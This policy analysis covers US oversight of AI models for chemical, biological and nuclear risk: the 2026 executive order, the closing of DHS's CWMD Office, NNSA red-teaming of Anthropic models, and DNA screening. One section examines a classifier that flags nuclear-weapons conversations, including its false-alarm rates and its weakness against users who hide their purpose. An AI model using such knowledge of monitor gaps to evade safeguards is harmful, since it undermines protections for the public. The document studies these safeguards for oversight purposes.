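The administration's attitude to oversight changed in spring 2026, when new models proved able to break into computer networks. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Officials had until 1 August to develop a classified way to benchmark models and a voluntary framework for access to them before release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

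The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence agency, first determines which systems count as "covered frontier models", after consulting the White House's cyber and science advisers and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a part of DHS. Under the order's text in the Federal Register, a developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The government may therefore see a model well before the public does.

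Trump's 2026 order resembles the release framework that DHS recommended in 2024, including in its preference for voluntary measures. Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* quotes a clause that rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But DHS wanted outside experts to test models for chemical and biological dangers, while the 2026 order puts an intelligence agency in charge of testing and focuses mainly on cyberattacks.

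The government forced or pressured some companies to cooperate. Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) says that government action made two of the most capable American models unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June. One was Anthropic's Fable. The Department of Commerce used export controls to force the withdrawal, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to organizations the government had vetted. OpenAI did not think this kind of process should become the "long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

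Callahan had listed export controls first among the existing laws the government could use. She was right about their strength, since in June 2026 the government took a leading model off the market without any new legislation. The episode also showed a drawback she had not emphasized, that an export control can stop a model without specifying which test the developer must pass or what it must fix.

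Critics with different politics reached similar conclusions about the new system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described it as involuntary licensing in practice, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called the framework voluntary "in name only". Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* described the order as part of a habit of using broad executive discretion to bypass ordinary rules. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it.

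DHS wanted common standards so that every developer would know what counted as safe enough, but developers can't prepare for criteria that are kept secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* includes a proposal that would partly address this problem. Federally funded research centers would act as outside assessors, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, since no such criteria exist at present.

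Staffing is another problem. The Brennan Center noted that Trump had not said how the NSA and CISA would find the people to test advanced models. Axios reported in *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) that former officials and industry leaders feared CISA no longer had the capacity to help utilities, banks and other critical infrastructure operators prepare for a wave of AI-driven cyberattacks. In *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*, Horizon announced a fellowship to place specialists in federal offices quickly, citing an "urgent shortage" of staff who understand AI security.

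Biology has also begun to get more attention. OpenAI invited more than 50 government experts to a meeting on biological defense in July 2025, and by August 2026 it had held a series of briefings on biological risks with the White House and half a dozen agencies. The meeting and briefings may lead to the shared understanding that DHS wanted, but they depend on what one company chooses to present.

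### The end of the CWMD Office

According to Talking Points Memo's *DOGE Poised to Nix WMD Office at DHS*, the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team, came close in 2025 to shutting the CWMD Office, which had written the recommendations. The office was vulnerable because Congress had never finished renewing the law that authorized it. In its fiscal year 2026 budget request, the administration then asked Congress for permission to dismantle the office.

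Callahan, who had left the government by then, argued against the closure in *The US can’t afford to dismantle DHS’s Weapons of Mass Destruction Office*, published in The Hill. She wrote that the office cost less than 1 per cent of the DHS budget and that much of its value lay in the relationships it built. Local officials in Seattle had told her that public health and public safety leaders met regularly only in the committees overseeing BioWatch, a network of air samplers. The same people were the first to detect COVID-19 in the United States, although BioWatch was not designed to detect the virus. This is a good argument for keeping the committees, but it doesn't show that they needed a separate office in Washington.

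In February 2026 a member of Congress introduced a bill to extend the office's authorization. PolicySoup's *H.R. 7512 (119th)* (2026) lists the bill as still in committee. But the administration proposed dismantling the office, and "Congress agreed" in the department's spending act that spring, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations* (2026).

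The Senate Appropriations Committee's explanatory statement, *Division C-Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2026*, divides about $375 million of the office's work among other parts of DHS. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) received the largest share, about $217 million, partly for training and support for biological detection. The Science and Technology Directorate received about $54 million, mostly for research. The Office of Strategy, Policy, and Plans took over the CBRN risk assessments and received $33 million for these and for planning detection systems. Congress also told the Secretary to appoint a senior official to coordinate the work, and to explain within 90 days how DHS would avoid any "degradation" of it.

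In a blog post on the reorganization, *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, Coyle (2026) thought some of the moves made sense. FEMA already runs much of the department's training, and border officers use the radiation scanners at ports. But Coyle was concerned that a civil servant coordinating other people's programs would have less authority in the department than an assistant secretary with an office and a budget. This matters particularly for the AI recommendations, because most of them need someone to persuade other agencies and private companies, which is easier for a senior official.

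DHS is still working on biological defense. Wilkinson (2026), in *DHS plans ‘large investments’ in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities*, reported that the Science and Technology Directorate planned to hire staff and add test sites for detecting biological threats. In September 2026 it also opened a prize competition for AI methods of detecting them. These plans put into practice the defensive uses of AI that DHS had praised in 2024, but they don't replace the work with developers.

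Callahan returned to the subject in October 2026. *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), a commentary published under her name by Federal News Network, called for collective action on AI to include rebuilding the government's expertise, starting immediately. Her 2024 plan had relied on officials who could write standards and recognize gaps in the law, so losing them damages voluntary oversight at least as much as it would damage regulation. She had led one of the offices that closed, so she was not a neutral judge. But other people reported the staff losses at the White House and raised the doubts about CAISI and CISA, and their accounts support her argument.

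### The recommendations in December 2026

The table compares what DHS recommended with what has happened since. "Adopted in another form" means a company or agency has done something similar, whether or not because of DHS's advice. "Unknown" means the outcome is unclear, not that nobody acted.

| Recommendation | Status | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Standard framework for evaluation and outside red-teaming before release | Adopted in another form | Voluntary testing agreements in 2024; an unpublished framework in 2026, mainly for cyber risks |
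| Reports of hazards after release | Unknown | |
| Test questions and thresholds for dangerous answers | Adopted in another form | Companies set their own thresholds for what models can do |
| Government leaves red-teaming of private models to developers | Dropped | The AI Safety Institute agreed to test models in 2024, and the 2026 order provides for government access |
| Graduated release of code and weights | Adopted in another form | Companies stage access to models on their own servers; practice for weights is unclear |
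| Protection of weights from theft | Adopted in another form | Anthropic included it in its own safety rules |
| Sensitive data kept out of training sets | Unknown | |
| Customer checks for specialized databases | Unknown | |
| Stricter access to biological and chemical design tools | Adopted in another form | OpenAI limits GPT-Rosalind to eligible laboratories |
| Customer checks for high-risk services, which could include cloud labs | Unknown | |
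| A responsible official in biological laboratories | Unknown | |
| Safe harbor for people who report dangers | Unknown | |
| Threat training for vetted evaluators | Unknown | |
| Common classification rules | Unknown | |
| AI added to the biodefense plan and three security memorandums | Unknown | |
| Regular sharing of threat information on AI and CBRN | Unknown | |
| Education for policymakers, scientists and the public | Unknown | |
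| Existing law used before new regulation | Adopted in another form | The government used export controls against two models in June 2026 |

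## The parallel tasks on nuclear risk, biology and synthetic DNA

DHS did only part of the government's work on AI and weapons. The Department of Energy handled the nuclear questions, the National Academies studied biology for the Department of Defense, and OSTP wrote the framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA. Section 4.4 also gave DHS the less noticed task of finding out how well that screening worked.

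### Nuclear weapons

The Energy Department's nuclear report is classified, and the public knows little beyond its existence. Callahan told FedScoop that the department "was asked" to write it in parallel with hers, but did not say who had asked. Section 4.4 does not mention a nuclear report, so the request probably came separately. The department had not finished the report by May 2024, and it is unclear whether it ever did.

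The Department of Energy's tests of AI models are better documented in public. Section 4.1(b) of the order required evaluation tools that covered nuclear proliferation and dangers to infrastructure and energy security as well as the weapons themselves. The tools also had to assess "near-term extrapolations" of what AI could do, so that the next generation of models would not make them obsolete. The department also had to develop guardrails.

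The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, the month DHS finished its report. NNSA specialists tried to get the model to give dangerous nuclear information. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading model in a top secret environment. The pilot later included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run until February 2025. Anthropic did not disclose the findings.

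A company can't easily do this testing alone, because the correct answers are secret. If a model describes part of a weapon, an employee without a security clearance may be unable to tell whether the description is accurate. The NNSA can check this, but only if the company gives it access to the model.

In October 2024 Biden issued a National Security Memorandum on AI that made the NNSA the lead agency for testing models for nuclear and radiological risk. The Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024) adds that the department was to coordinate with other agencies on chemical and biological threats. Officials' statements in May had left it unclear which agency was responsible for radiological weapons, and the memorandum settled this, at least for testing.

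### A filter for nuclear conversations

After a year of tests, the NNSA and Anthropic began building a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to detect dangerous nuclear conversations. The NNSA listed signs that distinguish talk of weapons development from talk of energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a security classification that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it and build the classifier from it.

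Because the NNSA had to protect secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' privacy, Anthropic tested the classifier on artificial prompts, more than 300 according to FedScoop. The NNSA then checked whether the classifier had labeled them correctly. The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2 per cent of all its labels were correct.

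These figures also reveal the mix of prompts. If *p* is the share that were harmful, the only errors were the 5.2 per cent of harmful prompts that the classifier missed, so:

0.052 × *p* = 0.038, which makes *p* about 0.73.

Nearly three quarters of the test prompts were therefore harmful, whereas harmful nuclear conversations are rare in real use. The test probably included only about 80 harmless prompts. Even with no false alarms on those 80, the true false-alarm rate could still be 3 or 4 per cent.

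False alarms matter a good deal when the target is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 people discuss nuclear matters with a chatbot and ten of them want to build a weapon. A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would flag about 1,000 innocent conversations along with nine or ten dangerous ones. Once Anthropic's classifier was running, it raised false alarms when events in the Middle East led people to ask about nuclear weapons. A second step, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless.

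The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic employees who did not know it was in use. This is better evidence than the artificial test, though it comes from the company that built the product, and the employees were deliberately writing alarming prompts. Someone hiding their purpose would be harder to catch. The classifier's accuracy also doesn't measure how much a model without it could help someone make a weapon, which was presumably the subject of the classified report.

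Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build something similar with the NNSA. The Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* now aims to give member companies a common understanding of nuclear and radiological threats, tests and safeguards.

The arrangement depends on good relations between the government and individual companies. On 27 February 2026 the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over safeguards (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech over AI safety*). Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, pointed out that the order might affect the nuclear work. The instruction to "immediately cease" working with the company's technology does not obviously distinguish between testing a model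 for danger and using it for office tasks. It is unclear whether the NNSA stopped.

Los Alamos National Laboratory, one of the Energy Department's nuclear weapons laboratories, set up a group on AI risks and presented its evaluations with OpenAI as support for Biden's order. OpenAI later said this work assessed how its most advanced models might help someone create a biological weapon, and that it expected the work to lead to collaboration on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The Energy Department was therefore also producing evidence about biology, although the public division of work had left biology to DHS and the National Academies.

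### The National Academies study

Biden's order gave the National Academies a more detailed question than it gave DHS. The Academies had to assess how AI could increase biological risks, particularly through generative models trained on biological data, and how it could reduce them. They also had to consider the possible consequences of training models on the government's own biological data, such as datasets on pathogens. The Department of Defense could add other concerns about AI and synthetic biology to the study.

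The study was due to go to five officials, including the chair of the Chief Data Officer Council, a body of federal data managers. Section 4.7 gave the council until 26 July 2024 to draft guidelines for checking whether releasing federal data could help someone develop CBRN weapons. The Academies published the study, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), in March 2025, more than seven months after that deadline, so the council could not have waited for it and still finished on time.

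The National Academies appointed a committee and published its findings as a consensus study, meaning that the members agreed on the text. One co-chair was Michael Imperiale, a University of Michigan virologist who had spent nine years on the government's National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, according to the Academies' *Assessing and Navigating Biosecurity Concerns and Benefits of Artificial Intelligence Use*. The project came under boards for the life sciences, computer science and arms control.

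The committee concentrated on biological design tools and the datasets used to train them. The National Academies described the committee's main concern as threats that spread from one host to another and could cause an epidemic or pandemic. This focus left out much of what DHS had to consider, including chemical weapons and, for the most part, chatbots.

The committee judged the tools by what AI adds to what people can already do, a difference it called ΔAI. A tool adds something if it designs a toxin faster than existing methods, but very little if it returns a toxin already described in textbooks. The National Academies suggested that the study could also be used with a framework from the 2018 report *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology*. That framework considers how usable a technology is, how well the result would work as a weapon, what an attacker would need and how far the authorities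 could limit the harm.

In 2023, CSET asked what framework experts would use to judge biological risk with and without AI. The Academies answered directly, but DHS never published an equivalent.

### What design tools could and could not do

The committee applied its question to three harmful uses of AI, and its findings became more reassuring as the biology became more complicated.

| Harmful use | What the committee found in 2025 |
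|---|---|
| Designing molecules, such as proteins and toxins | Existing tools could do this |
| Changing an existing pathogen to make it more harmful | Tools offered limited help, because suitable data were scarce |
| Designing a new virus from scratch | No existing tool could do this |

Designing toxins, the one thing the tools did well, was the least likely to start a pandemic, because a toxin can poison people but does not reproduce. A virus has to enter cells, copy itself and spread, and a model can learn to design for these abilities only from data that link genetic sequences to them. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a commentary on the study, notes that good datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures. The tools are strongest in those areas.

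Even a successful design still has to be made and tested. *From capability uplift to capability governance*, a 2026 article, summarizes the committee's view that AI helps greatly with ideas and design, but that laboratory validation is still a major bottleneck. One committee member wrote on The Connected Ideas Project that the truth was "neither so dire nor so utopian" as the public debate suggested.

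The Arc Institute's AI-designed bacteriophages soon raised doubts about the finding on viruses. The finding still holds if read strictly, because the researchers started from a known virus and the resulting viruses infect only bacteria. But *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, also from 2026, reports concern that similar methods might work for small viruses with pandemic potential. It also describes models that increasingly predict effects researchers once had to measure in animals, which is relevant to the finding in the second row of the table. Both findings were about the tools of early 2025 and may not hold for later ones.

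Language models have meanwhile improved at the planning and design work that the committee considered AI's strength. In September 2026 Anthropic reported an exercise in which five teams of biologists and AI specialists had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, and three had general microbiologists. The teams with plant disease specialists did slightly better overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best general team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The model seems to have supplied much of the expertise that the general teams lacked, at least for planning, though five teams are too few to show how much.

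The same model, Claude Mythos 5.1, was much weaker at invention. Experts who tested it on dangerous scenarios found that it rarely produced new ideas and kept returning to the same design. None rated it as helpful as a world-leading specialist. Biology experts gave its help a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4. Two chemistry experts compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero. This sharp disagreement shows the risk of relying on a handful of experts, as DHS had to do in 2024.

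### Two answers to the biological question

The 2024 report and the Academies study both treated specialized design tools as a separate problem from chatbots, and both described physical production as a remaining obstacle.

DHS and the Academies committee reasoned differently, though. DHS asked whether AI would lower barriers for someone who wanted a weapon, while the committee asked what a tool could design and what data it would need. DHS's approach covers more of what matters for security, including reckless companies, badly enforced rules and laboratories that don't know their customers. But the committee's approach produces claims that other scientists can test. One working virus designed from scratch would refute its finding that no tool can design one, whereas DHS's main finding was too vague to refute.

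Their recommendations on data differ. DHS wanted agencies and companies to keep sensitive biological data out of public training sets. The committee considered shortages of good data an obstacle to medicine and biodefense, and wanted the government to invest in more of it. The government could pursue both aims by funding broadly useful data and guarding the small part that shows what makes a pathogen dangerous. But an official deciding which data to guard would probably draw the line in different places depending on which document they followed.

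The committee handled this with an "if-then" approach. If researchers assemble a certain kind of dataset, the government should watch for the ability that a model could learn from it. If the ability appears, the government should look for harmful results and respond. In *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025), a researcher at the University of Virginia praised this as more pragmatic than blanket restrictions based on hypothetical risks.

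The conditional approach avoids burdening scientists for dangers that may never arrive, but someone has to keep watching and act quickly if the condition is met. A dataset can also be public before anyone realizes what it makes possible. DHS's preference for protection in advance reduces that risk but prevents more research.

### Screening synthetic DNA

Researchers routinely order custom DNA by mail from companies that make it. Most use it for ordinary science, but some sequences code for toxins or make a pathogen more dangerous. Before Biden's order, screening for such sequences was voluntary. The Department of Health and Human Services had issued non-binding guidelines in 2010 and revised them in 2023, and most of the companies screened as members of an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, according to CSET.

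OSTP issued its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* on 29 April 2024. It asked suppliers to check the sequence and the customer, report suspicious orders, keep records and state publicly that they followed the framework. The framework also covered manufacturers of benchtop synthesizers, machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA. CSET had asked whether the government would include them, since a buyer with one no longer has to send each order to a supplier.

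The framework relied on federal research grants. Scientists who received them would have to buy from suppliers that followed the framework, so a supplier that refused would lose a large group of customers. CSET thought this would reach most biological research but miss a lone attacker with no federal grant, who could look for a supplier outside the system. Closing that gap would require a law from Congress.

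DHS's second task was to show whether the screening worked. It had to develop its own framework for "structured evaluation and stress testing" of the checks on sequences and customers, then report to the White House every year. A supplier's public statement that it follows the rules is, by itself, weak evidence that its screening works. DHS could have arranged test orders, for example, and counted how many each supplier stopped.

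It is unclear whether DHS produced either document. The deadline for the testing framework fell in late October 2024, less than three months before Trump revoked the order. Even if DHS met the deadline, a full year of testing would have ended in October 2025, when the duty to report no longer existed. The small CWMD Office was also losing political support by then, although the order assigned the task to the Secretary without naming an office.

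According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, the need for testing has grown because researchers have used AI-designed sequences to test screening tools, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology thinks current tools could miss some of these sequences.

On 5 May 2025, Trump signed *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, an executive order mainly about experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. It gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace Biden's screening framework. It kept the link to research funding and added a stronger penalty: a grant recipient who broke the rules could lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. It also called for a strategy on research without federal funding, including proposals for new laws where the government lacked authority. On paper, this went further than Biden's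 order towards closing the gap that CSET had identified.

The passage on screening did not renew DHS's duty to stress-test screening. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration called for enforcement that went beyond suppliers' own statements and for a way to share information about suspicious customers. But the replacement framework was still missing a year after its deadline, so suppliers had to decide how much to spend on meeting standards that might soon change.

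### Dividing the subject

Splitting the work had advantages. The NNSA could use weapons knowledge that DHS's interviewers could not have discussed with a company. The Academies could recruit independent scientists and publish their reasoning, so readers who disagree with a finding can identify the step they think is wrong. OSTP could set conditions for grants at many agencies at once. DHS would have done most of this badly in a single report due in 180 days.

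The three assessments used different measures. DHS gathered opinions about types of model, the Academies compared design tools with existing methods, and the NNSA tested particular models in secret. An official with money for one more safeguard could not tell from these results whether to spend it on nuclear, chemical or biological risks. The secrecy of the nuclear work makes the comparison impossible for outsiders, and hard even for government readers of the Academies' work who lack the right clearance.

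Chemical weapons received the least coverage under this arrangement. Biology had its own study, synthetic DNA had a framework, and nuclear weapons had a classified report. Chemical weapons shared the DHS report with biology and had no separate study under section 4.4. Section 4.2 showed the same priorities. Until the government issued testing guidance, it required developers to report any red-teaming results on biological weapons, but did not list chemical, radiological or nuclear ones.

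Apparently nobody has published one assessment of AI that covers all four kinds of weapon. Callahan said her office's report discussed CBRN threats "generally", but the office left the nuclear and radiological questions to the Energy Department. DHS had compared all four before in its integrated terrorism risk assessments, but those did not consider AI. Officials may have combined the DHS and Energy Department reports in a classified document.

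Since then the government has made more progress on joint testing than on a joint assessment. On 5 May 2026 CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before and after release. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, developers may supply versions with reduced safeguards, and specialists from several agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that the tests would take place in classified environments. MeriTalk reported that CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

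Some of this work is made public in a limited form. OpenAI has described testing its safeguards against biological misuse with American and British government institutes, and said this work made its products safer. Companies can use such tests to find what to repair. If nuclear, chemical and biological specialists all tested the same model, the taskforce could also compare how much the model helps with each kind of weapon, which none of the separate studies of 2024 and 2025 could do. Ranking the four risks would still require intelligence on who wants these weapons and estimates of how many people each could kill.

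## How much the report took from earlier terrorism risk assessments

DHS's integrated assessments of 2008 and 2011 ranked chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons on one scale, and by October 2023 the CWMD Office was producing CBRN risk assessments for the department. Judging by the public accounts, the office's response to Biden's request on AI kept the earlier assessments' description of how an attack happens, but the office did not publish calculations like theirs.

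In the table, "not publicly known" means that officials' statements and press accounts do not settle the point.

| Item | Terrorism risk assessments | The 2024 report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | Agents, 28 of them in the first BTRA | Types of AI model | Changed |
| Attacker | Terrorists who must get through a series of stages | "Malign actors" who face barriers that AI may lower | Continued |
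| Probability | Experts' numbers, with ranges | Words such as "may" and "could" in the published quotations | Not publicly known |
| Consequences | Expected deaths, and later economic losses | Harm in general terms in the published quotations | Not publicly known |
| Sources of judgment | A contractor's experts and intelligence analysts | AI developers, academics, allies and federal specialists | Continued, with different experts |
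| Interagency review | Little for the first BTRA, regular working groups by 2011 | Repeated rounds of comment | Continued |
| Secrecy | Classified | Public about eight weeks after submission | Changed |
| Product | A ranking of agents by risk | Findings and more than a dozen recommendations | Changed |
| User | Agencies that buy medicines and detectors or plan responses | The President, then AI developers and federal agencies | Changed |

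### The case for continuity

The report's description of the attacker is the best evidence that the office worked from the older assessments. In an event tree, a terrorist has to choose an agent, obtain it, produce it and release it, and can fail at any stage. The attacker in the 2024 DHS report faces much the same sequence. Nextgov reported that AI could help such a person learn about a weapon's composition, development and delivery, while access to a laboratory was still a hurdle. Those three topics match the tree's phases of selection, production and attack fairly well. The ability to "conceptualize and conduct" attacks, a phrase Bloomberg Government quoted, covers the whole tree.

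Callahan's idea of "pathway defeat", in which the government puts obstacles at several stages, depends on the same multiplication that an analyst does thousands of times when solving an event tree. If three obstacles each stop half of the people who reach them, one in eight gets through (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5).

The office also relied on experts for the same reason DHS had in 2006, which was that there had been too few attacks to calculate how often they occur. Callahan told the Washington AI Network that there were "not yet major chemical and biological threats created by AI".

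Callahan described CBRN threats on the podcast as having a low probability and a high impact, which she considered a reason to prepare for them. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation had used almost the same words to criticize DHS's earlier work. Its *Background on Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) complained of a bias toward "low-probability high-consequence worst-case scenarios".

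Two other similarities are weaker evidence. The office grouped chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats together, but Biden's order had already done that. And when the podcast's host suggested that the office had a different way of looking at threats, Callahan replied that it was "not necessarily a new way to look at threats". Her remark may not have been about method, because she then said that the aim was to preempt the threats and gave the example of internet advertisers' voluntary privacy rules in the early 2000s. She did not mention the BTRA or any other terrorism risk assessment.

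### The case for a departure

The public accounts of the 2024 report include no ranking and no estimates of probability or deaths. DHS could have made estimates and kept them classified, but its stated purpose did not require any. In its announcement, DHS (2024) said the work would further "longer-term objectives" for safe AI and guide possible policy across the government. Officials can use a ranking of agents to decide which vaccine to buy first, but the office wanted to tell AI developers how to test their models.

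Callahan wanted developers to be able to recognize a chemical or biological threat and remove it from the model or, better still, keep it out from the start. A ranking of agents would have helped a company with time to test only ten decide which ones to test. But a public list of the agents that worry the government most would also help an attacker choose. The unclassified guidance she had in mind was meant to avoid this.

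The change from agents to types of AI model matters because the two don't belong on the same list. Unlike anthrax, which is a weapon, a chatbot is a tool that could help someone make many different weapons, so an analyst can't simply add "biological design tools" to a list of agents. To use both units, DHS would have to ask what each type of model adds for each agent. The 28 agents in the first BTRA and the three types of model in the 2024 report make 84 combinations, each with several stages where AI might help.

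In 2024, DHS also went beyond terrorism by warning about unintended research outcomes. The BTRA dealt with deliberate attacks, and an accident has no attacker whose aims an analyst could study. Samuel Howerton, chief scientist of the DHS Science and Technology Directorate, brought up both risks at an event in September 2026. He said he regularly worried about biological agents escaping through people with bad intentions or people who are "just kind of stupid as scientists can be sometimes", as Wilkinson reported.

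The evidence that the report departed from earlier assessments is stronger for its method and purpose. The office seems to have borrowed the risk analysts' description of an attack and used it to organize a policy paper. This fits the order, which asked about the "potential" for misuse and set no standard for measuring it. A shrinking staff with 180 days could also be expected to take this approach, since eliciting thousands of probabilities for each agent would have taken far longer than interviewing the companies.

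### The promise to add AI to the standing assessments

In June 2024 a DHS spokesperson told Nextgov that the CWMD Office would "integrate AI analysis into established threat and risk assessments" and into its planning and buying for federal, state, local, tribal and territorial partners. The spokesperson committed the office only to "explore" how to put the report's recommendations into practice, gave no date and did not name the assessments.

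No public evidence shows that DHS carried out the part of its promise about risk assessments. This is weaker evidence of failure than it would be for most government promises, because DHS classifies its terrorism risk assessments and could have added AI to one without announcing it. The schedule may also have made the promise hard to keep. DHS said in 2011 that it would update the assessments every four years, so the editions after the 2016 BTRA would have been due in 2020, 2024 and 2028. If DHS kept to that schedule, analysts would have had to add AI to an edition that was probably well advanced when the spokesperson made the promise.

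Congress later agreed to dismantle the CWMD Office, which had made the promise, in the spending act for fiscal year 2026, and moved the CBRN risk assessments to the Office of Strategy, Policy, and Plans. A spending record of 14 July 2026 from the White House's budget office still listed a research and development account in the CWMD Office's name, with money available until 2028 (OMB, 2026). The account could remain open after the office closed, and it would not have paid for the risk assessments. It is unclear whether the analysts who now produce the assessments consider themselves bound by the promise, which a CWMD Office spokesperson made to a reporter.

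There is more evidence for the part about planning and buying. Wilkinson wrote that biosurveillance, which includes detecting biological, chemical and agricultural threats, had become one of the Science and Technology Directorate's top three priorities at a time when AI and other new technologies were changing the threats. The directorate already tests detectors in the New York subway, in boxes that each hold about 16 different devices, and may expand this work to Austin, Miami and Seattle. In May 2026 DHS asked industry how AI could improve biosurveillance. This suggests that AI now influences what the department plans to buy. But officials can buy a detector on a general sense that the danger is growing, and these plans don't show whether anyone estimated how much AI adds to the risk.

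The "threat assessments" in the promise could also have meant other work, such as the Homeland Threat Assessment, a broad public survey of dangers to the country. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported that DHS's 2024 edition described domestic extremists and criminals as the most likely users of CBRN weapons. Such people rarely have access to a government's laboratories or scientists, so AI's help to novices matters more in their case than in a hostile state's. An integrated assessment would combine this judgment about who might attack with evidence on how much AI would help them.

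### Putting AI into the calculation

The invented example used earlier for the BTRA shows what such an assessment would require. Its four numbers are the attempts a year, the chances of production and release, and the deaths from a release:

0.02 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 1 expected death a year.

Suppose that AI raises the chance of successful production from 0.1 to 0.2 and changes nothing else. Then:

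0.02 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 2 expected deaths a year.

An event tree can account for this if someone supplies the new probability. In 2024 DHS would have had to ask experts for it. Since then, the Active Site laboratory trial with novices has provided a rough figure for a typical task. If the same factor applied to production as a whole, the risk in the example would be 1.42 expected deaths a year, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range is too wide to show whether AI increases the danger, and the trial tested novices using models from mid-2025. But the estimate draws on an experiment that other researchers can repeat, unlike most of the numbers in the BTRA.

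The harder problem is that terrorists may respond to better odds. If the group hears that production has become easier and makes 0.03 attempts a year instead of 0.02, the result is:

0.03 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 3 expected deaths a year.

Half of the increase from 1 death to 3 now comes from the group's decision to try more often, so an analyst who assumes the attacker's choices stay fixed will report 2 deaths instead of 3.

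Attempts could also rise without any real improvement in terrorists' abilities. In the Active Site trial, participants without AI became more convinced over time that it would have helped them. If terrorists share this belief but AI does not help with production, attempts rise to 0.03 a year while the chance of success stays at 0.1, and the risk is 1.5 expected deaths a year. DHS argued in 2008 that attackers act on the damage they expect, which may differ from the true figure. That argument applies well to AI because people's opinions of it differ so much.

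AI could also change which agent a group chooses. Suppose the agent in the example is A, and another agent, B, would kill 5,000 people but is so hard to make that production succeeds only one time in a hundred. With the other numbers unchanged, B's risk is 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 5,000, or 0.5 expected deaths a year if the group always chooses it. A's risk is 1, so a group that wants to kill as many people as possible will choose A. If AI raises the chance of producing B to 0.04 and does nothing for A, B's risk rises to 2 and the group will choose B instead.

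Experts who thought, before AI, that the group had a 90 per cent chance of choosing A and a 10 per cent chance of choosing B would have put the total risk at 0.95. If they keep those percentages, they now get 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2, or 1.1. That is an increase of about 16 per cent, although the danger from a group that chooses the deadlier option has doubled.

### When the ranking stays the same

If DHS reports each agent's risk as a share of the total, as it did in the 2006 BTRA, even a correct calculation can hide the effect of AI. Suppose that agent C causes 6 expected deaths a year and agent D causes 2, giving shares of 0.75 and 0.25. If AI doubles the expected deaths from both agents, to 12 and 4, the shares stay the same. An official who sees only the shares would conclude that AI had made no difference, although it had added eight expected deaths a year.

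An uneven effect would change the shares, but in a misleading way. If AI doubles the risk from D and does not change the risk from C, the shares become 0.6 and 0.4. C now looks less dangerous than before, and an official might cut spending on it for no good reason.

This problem matters more for AI than for the detector the National Academies committee imagined in 2008, because a general-purpose chatbot can explain things, find documents and correct mistakes on any subject, and so is likely to help with many agents at once. The more evenly AI helps across agents, the less its effect shows in a ranking by shares. DHS could easily fix this by publishing the number of deaths, or at least showing it to the report's readers.

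### The other criticisms of 2008

The National Academies committee made 13 recommendations, and several would apply to an assessment of AI. The most important, as the examples show, is that DHS treat terrorists as intelligent adversaries. The committee suggested three models as improvements. In one of them, a decision tree, the attackers choose whichever option does the most damage, so the tree would immediately show the switch from A to B. But to keep the model simple, the committee removed the stage for how often a group attacks, which it considered one of the two most problematic. An analyst using that tree would calculate the damage per attempt and miss a rise from 0.02 to 0.03 attempts a year, just as an analyst with the old tree would. To assess AI, DHS would need to model both how attackers choose and how often they attack, and the committee warned that a single model might not be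 enough.

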